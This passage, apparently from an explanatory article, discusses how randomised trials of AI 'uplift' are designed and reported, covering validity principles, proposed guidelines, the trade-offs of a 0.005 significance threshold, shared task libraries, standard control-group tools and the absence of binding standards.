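| Construct validity | Does the study measure what it claims to? | The mechanic scores speed instead of whether the gears work |
| Internal validity | Did the AI cause the difference? | People in the control group use chatbots on their phones |
| External validity | Does the result hold for other people and settings? | Everyone in the trial is an engineering student |
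| Statistical conclusion validity | Does the statistical evidence support the claim? | Only ten people take part |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can others check the study and repeat it? | The organiser doesn't record which chatbot people used |

Doing well on one principle doesn't make up for failing another. Even a perfectly randomised trial gives what the guidelines call "a credible answer to the wrong question" if the mechanic scores only speed.

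The 33 guidelines turn these principles into specific recommendations. One is that researchers should track how much participants use the AI and define in advance what counts as following the instructions, such as using it on more than 80% of tasks. The programmers in METR's first trial would have narrowly met that threshold on average, since they used AI on about 84% of the tasks where they were allowed to. The Maryland students, most of whom never opened the assistant, would have fallen far short.

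Another guideline is to give both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group. If the AI group in the bicycle trial used an app that also organised repair videos by fault, the organiser couldn't tell whether the chatbot or the video library had helped. The guideline is good for studying what a model contributes, but less suitable for studying a commercial product, because customers get the interface along with the model.

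A third proposed standard is that researchers should not change how they score results during a study or, if they have to, should report the results under both methods. Hong and colleagues lowered their pass mark for producing a virus, so the standard would rightly require them to report results under both marks, because a reader may want to know whether the conclusion depends on the new one.

The guideline that would help most with comparisons is to report the number of people in each group, the averages, the standard deviations and exact p-values. Other researchers need these figures to properly convert one measure into another or combine several small trials, and a system card that gives only a ratio of 2.5 doesn't include them.

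The guidelines also include a template for stating a result. The laboratory trial's result fits the template: among 153 novices over eight weeks, access to the leading models of mid-2025, compared with the internet alone, changed the share who completed the core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9). The six experts' comments in the o1 card don't fit, because they include no estimated change and no comparison group.

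Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. They are also hard for a small team to follow, since they require public data, independent checks and enough participants to compare subgroups. The guidelines advise against adopting only some of them, on the grounds that each depends on the others. That is too strict if the aim is to compare studies. A report that gave the population, the control group's tools, the model version, the time allowed and the raw results would be far more useful than most system cards, even if it met none of the other guidelines.

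### Testing the 0.005 threshold

The most contentious guideline requires a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects, with possible exceptions for direct replications and very large preregistered trials. The reasons for the stricter threshold are that early studies set precedents for the whole field and that researchers can try many analyses until one looks significant.

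Suppose researchers run 100 trials, and AI makes people more dangerous in 20 of them and has no effect in the other 80. Each trial has enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 0.05 significance level.

| | Threshold of 0.05 | Threshold of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Real effects detected | 16 | 10 |
| Real effects missed | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms | 4 | 0.4 |

The stricter threshold of 0.005 makes a significant result much more trustworthy. About 4% of significant results are false alarms at that threshold, compared with a fifth (4 of 20) at 0.05. But it prevents fewer than four false alarms while missing six additional dangerous models, so it is worthwhile only if a false alarm does at least 1.7 times as much damage as a missed danger (6/3.6 ≈ 1.7). That might be true for a journal worried about exaggerated claims of productivity, but for a developer deciding whether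 a model needs safeguards, a missed danger is usually much worse.

The laboratory trial shows how demanding the threshold is. For growing cells, the p-value was 0.059 overall and 0.025 among people who attended regularly, and neither is close to passing. In the control group, 42 of 76 people (55%) succeeded. The AI group would have needed 59 successes out of 77 (77%) to pass, but it had 53 (69%). The main result of the computer-based study easily passes.

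Researchers can recover the lost power by recruiting about 70% more people. The guidelines advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. A study needs roughly 330 to 590 participants in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size at the 0.005 level. That is at least three times as many as in the median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed. With nine people per group, as in some developers' trials, AI would have to raise scores by about two standard deviations for the study to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

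The guidelines ask researchers to treat p-values as a matter of degree, call weaker evidence "suggestive", and report the size of the effect with its confidence interval. They don't say to ignore a p-value of 0.02, and a developer that followed them would still take the cell-growing result seriously. But someone who wants to release a model might consider only the threshold and ignore the other advice.

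For safety decisions, it would make more sense to apply the strict threshold to the claim that a model is safe. The developer would have to rule out, at the 0.005 level, the smallest gain considered worrying. In the laboratory trial, the upper limit for the gain at that level is about 10 percentage points, so the trial would pass if the smallest worrying gain were 15 points but fail if it were 5. Under this rule, a small trial would count against release because it could rule out only large gains.

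### Shared tasks, agreed controls and fixed models

Better reporting makes differences between studies visible but doesn't remove them. The specialists interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that research teams share more of their materials, starting with a library of tasks. One specialist expected "huge economies of scale", because several organisations could split the cost of designing and checking each task. Before a study began, researchers could also ask subject experts and decision-makers how well a task represented the real-world task and what different results would imply. That would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result afterwards.

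Researchers building a shared library of tasks may favour skills that are easy to score, such as measuring drops of liquid correctly, over skills that are harder to score, such as recognising that an experiment has gone wrong. If every team used that library, all their studies would neglect the same skills, and their agreement would look more reassuring than it should.

Tasks also become less useful over time. Participants may find the answers online, as some did in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and developers may train new models on published tasks. Tasks can also become too easy as models improve. If the AI group can complete a task almost perfectly, that task can't show whether the next model helps people more. The AI Safety Institute found that LLMs' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, though the models were working alone.

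One solution would be to replace tasks gradually and keep a few old ones in each new trial. Suppose one trial finds an uplift of 10 points on a task, and a later trial finds 20 points on the same task and 5 on a new one. AI would seem to have become less helpful if the later trial had used only the new task, but uplift doubled on the old task, so the new one is probably just harder. The old tasks would have to stay secret between trials, which limits how widely teams could share them.

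The interviewees also wanted standard sets of tools for control groups in common settings, such as academic research and professional services. For novice biology, a standard set might be the internet with AI sites and AI search summaries blocked on the network. If both biology studies had used this set, their control groups would have had the same tools. But the standard sets would need revising as people's habits change, and after each revision, new studies would no longer be comparable with earlier ones. Researchers could avoid this by including both the old and new control groups for a while, though they would need to recruit more people.

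Keeping old model versions available and unchanged would help researchers compare results over time. A developer could keep an old version in a secure research environment without offering it to the public. A later trial could then give one group the old model and another the new one, which would be far more reliable than comparing results from different years and different volunteers. This depends on developers, who would have to pay to keep old models running and could refuse access to a team they expected to embarrass them.

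### Who has to follow the rules

None of these proposals is binding. The guidelines, presented at a workshop in 2026, are labeled "not a finalized standard" in their own text. Paskov, Wei and colleagues published their interviews, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), as a RAND working paper, a format intended partly to invite informal peer review.

In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute wrote that safety testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice". The institute is not a regulator, so it can't impose a method on developers. More than two years later, the guidelines still described AI evaluation as lacking common standards. The EU's Code of Practice mentions uplift studies, but it is voluntary. It is unclear whether the Frontier Model Forum, the American standards agency NIST or the European standards bodies have since adopted binding rules for these studies.

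Adoption could be slow. The open-science guidelines behind the fifth principle date from 2015, and their organisers spent a decade refining them as thousands of journals and organisations adopted them. According to the 2026 proposal, its standards will probably spread at a similar pace. Funders and journals could speed this up by requiring a few items for funding or publication, but that wouldn't affect a developer that pays for its own trial and reports it in its system card.
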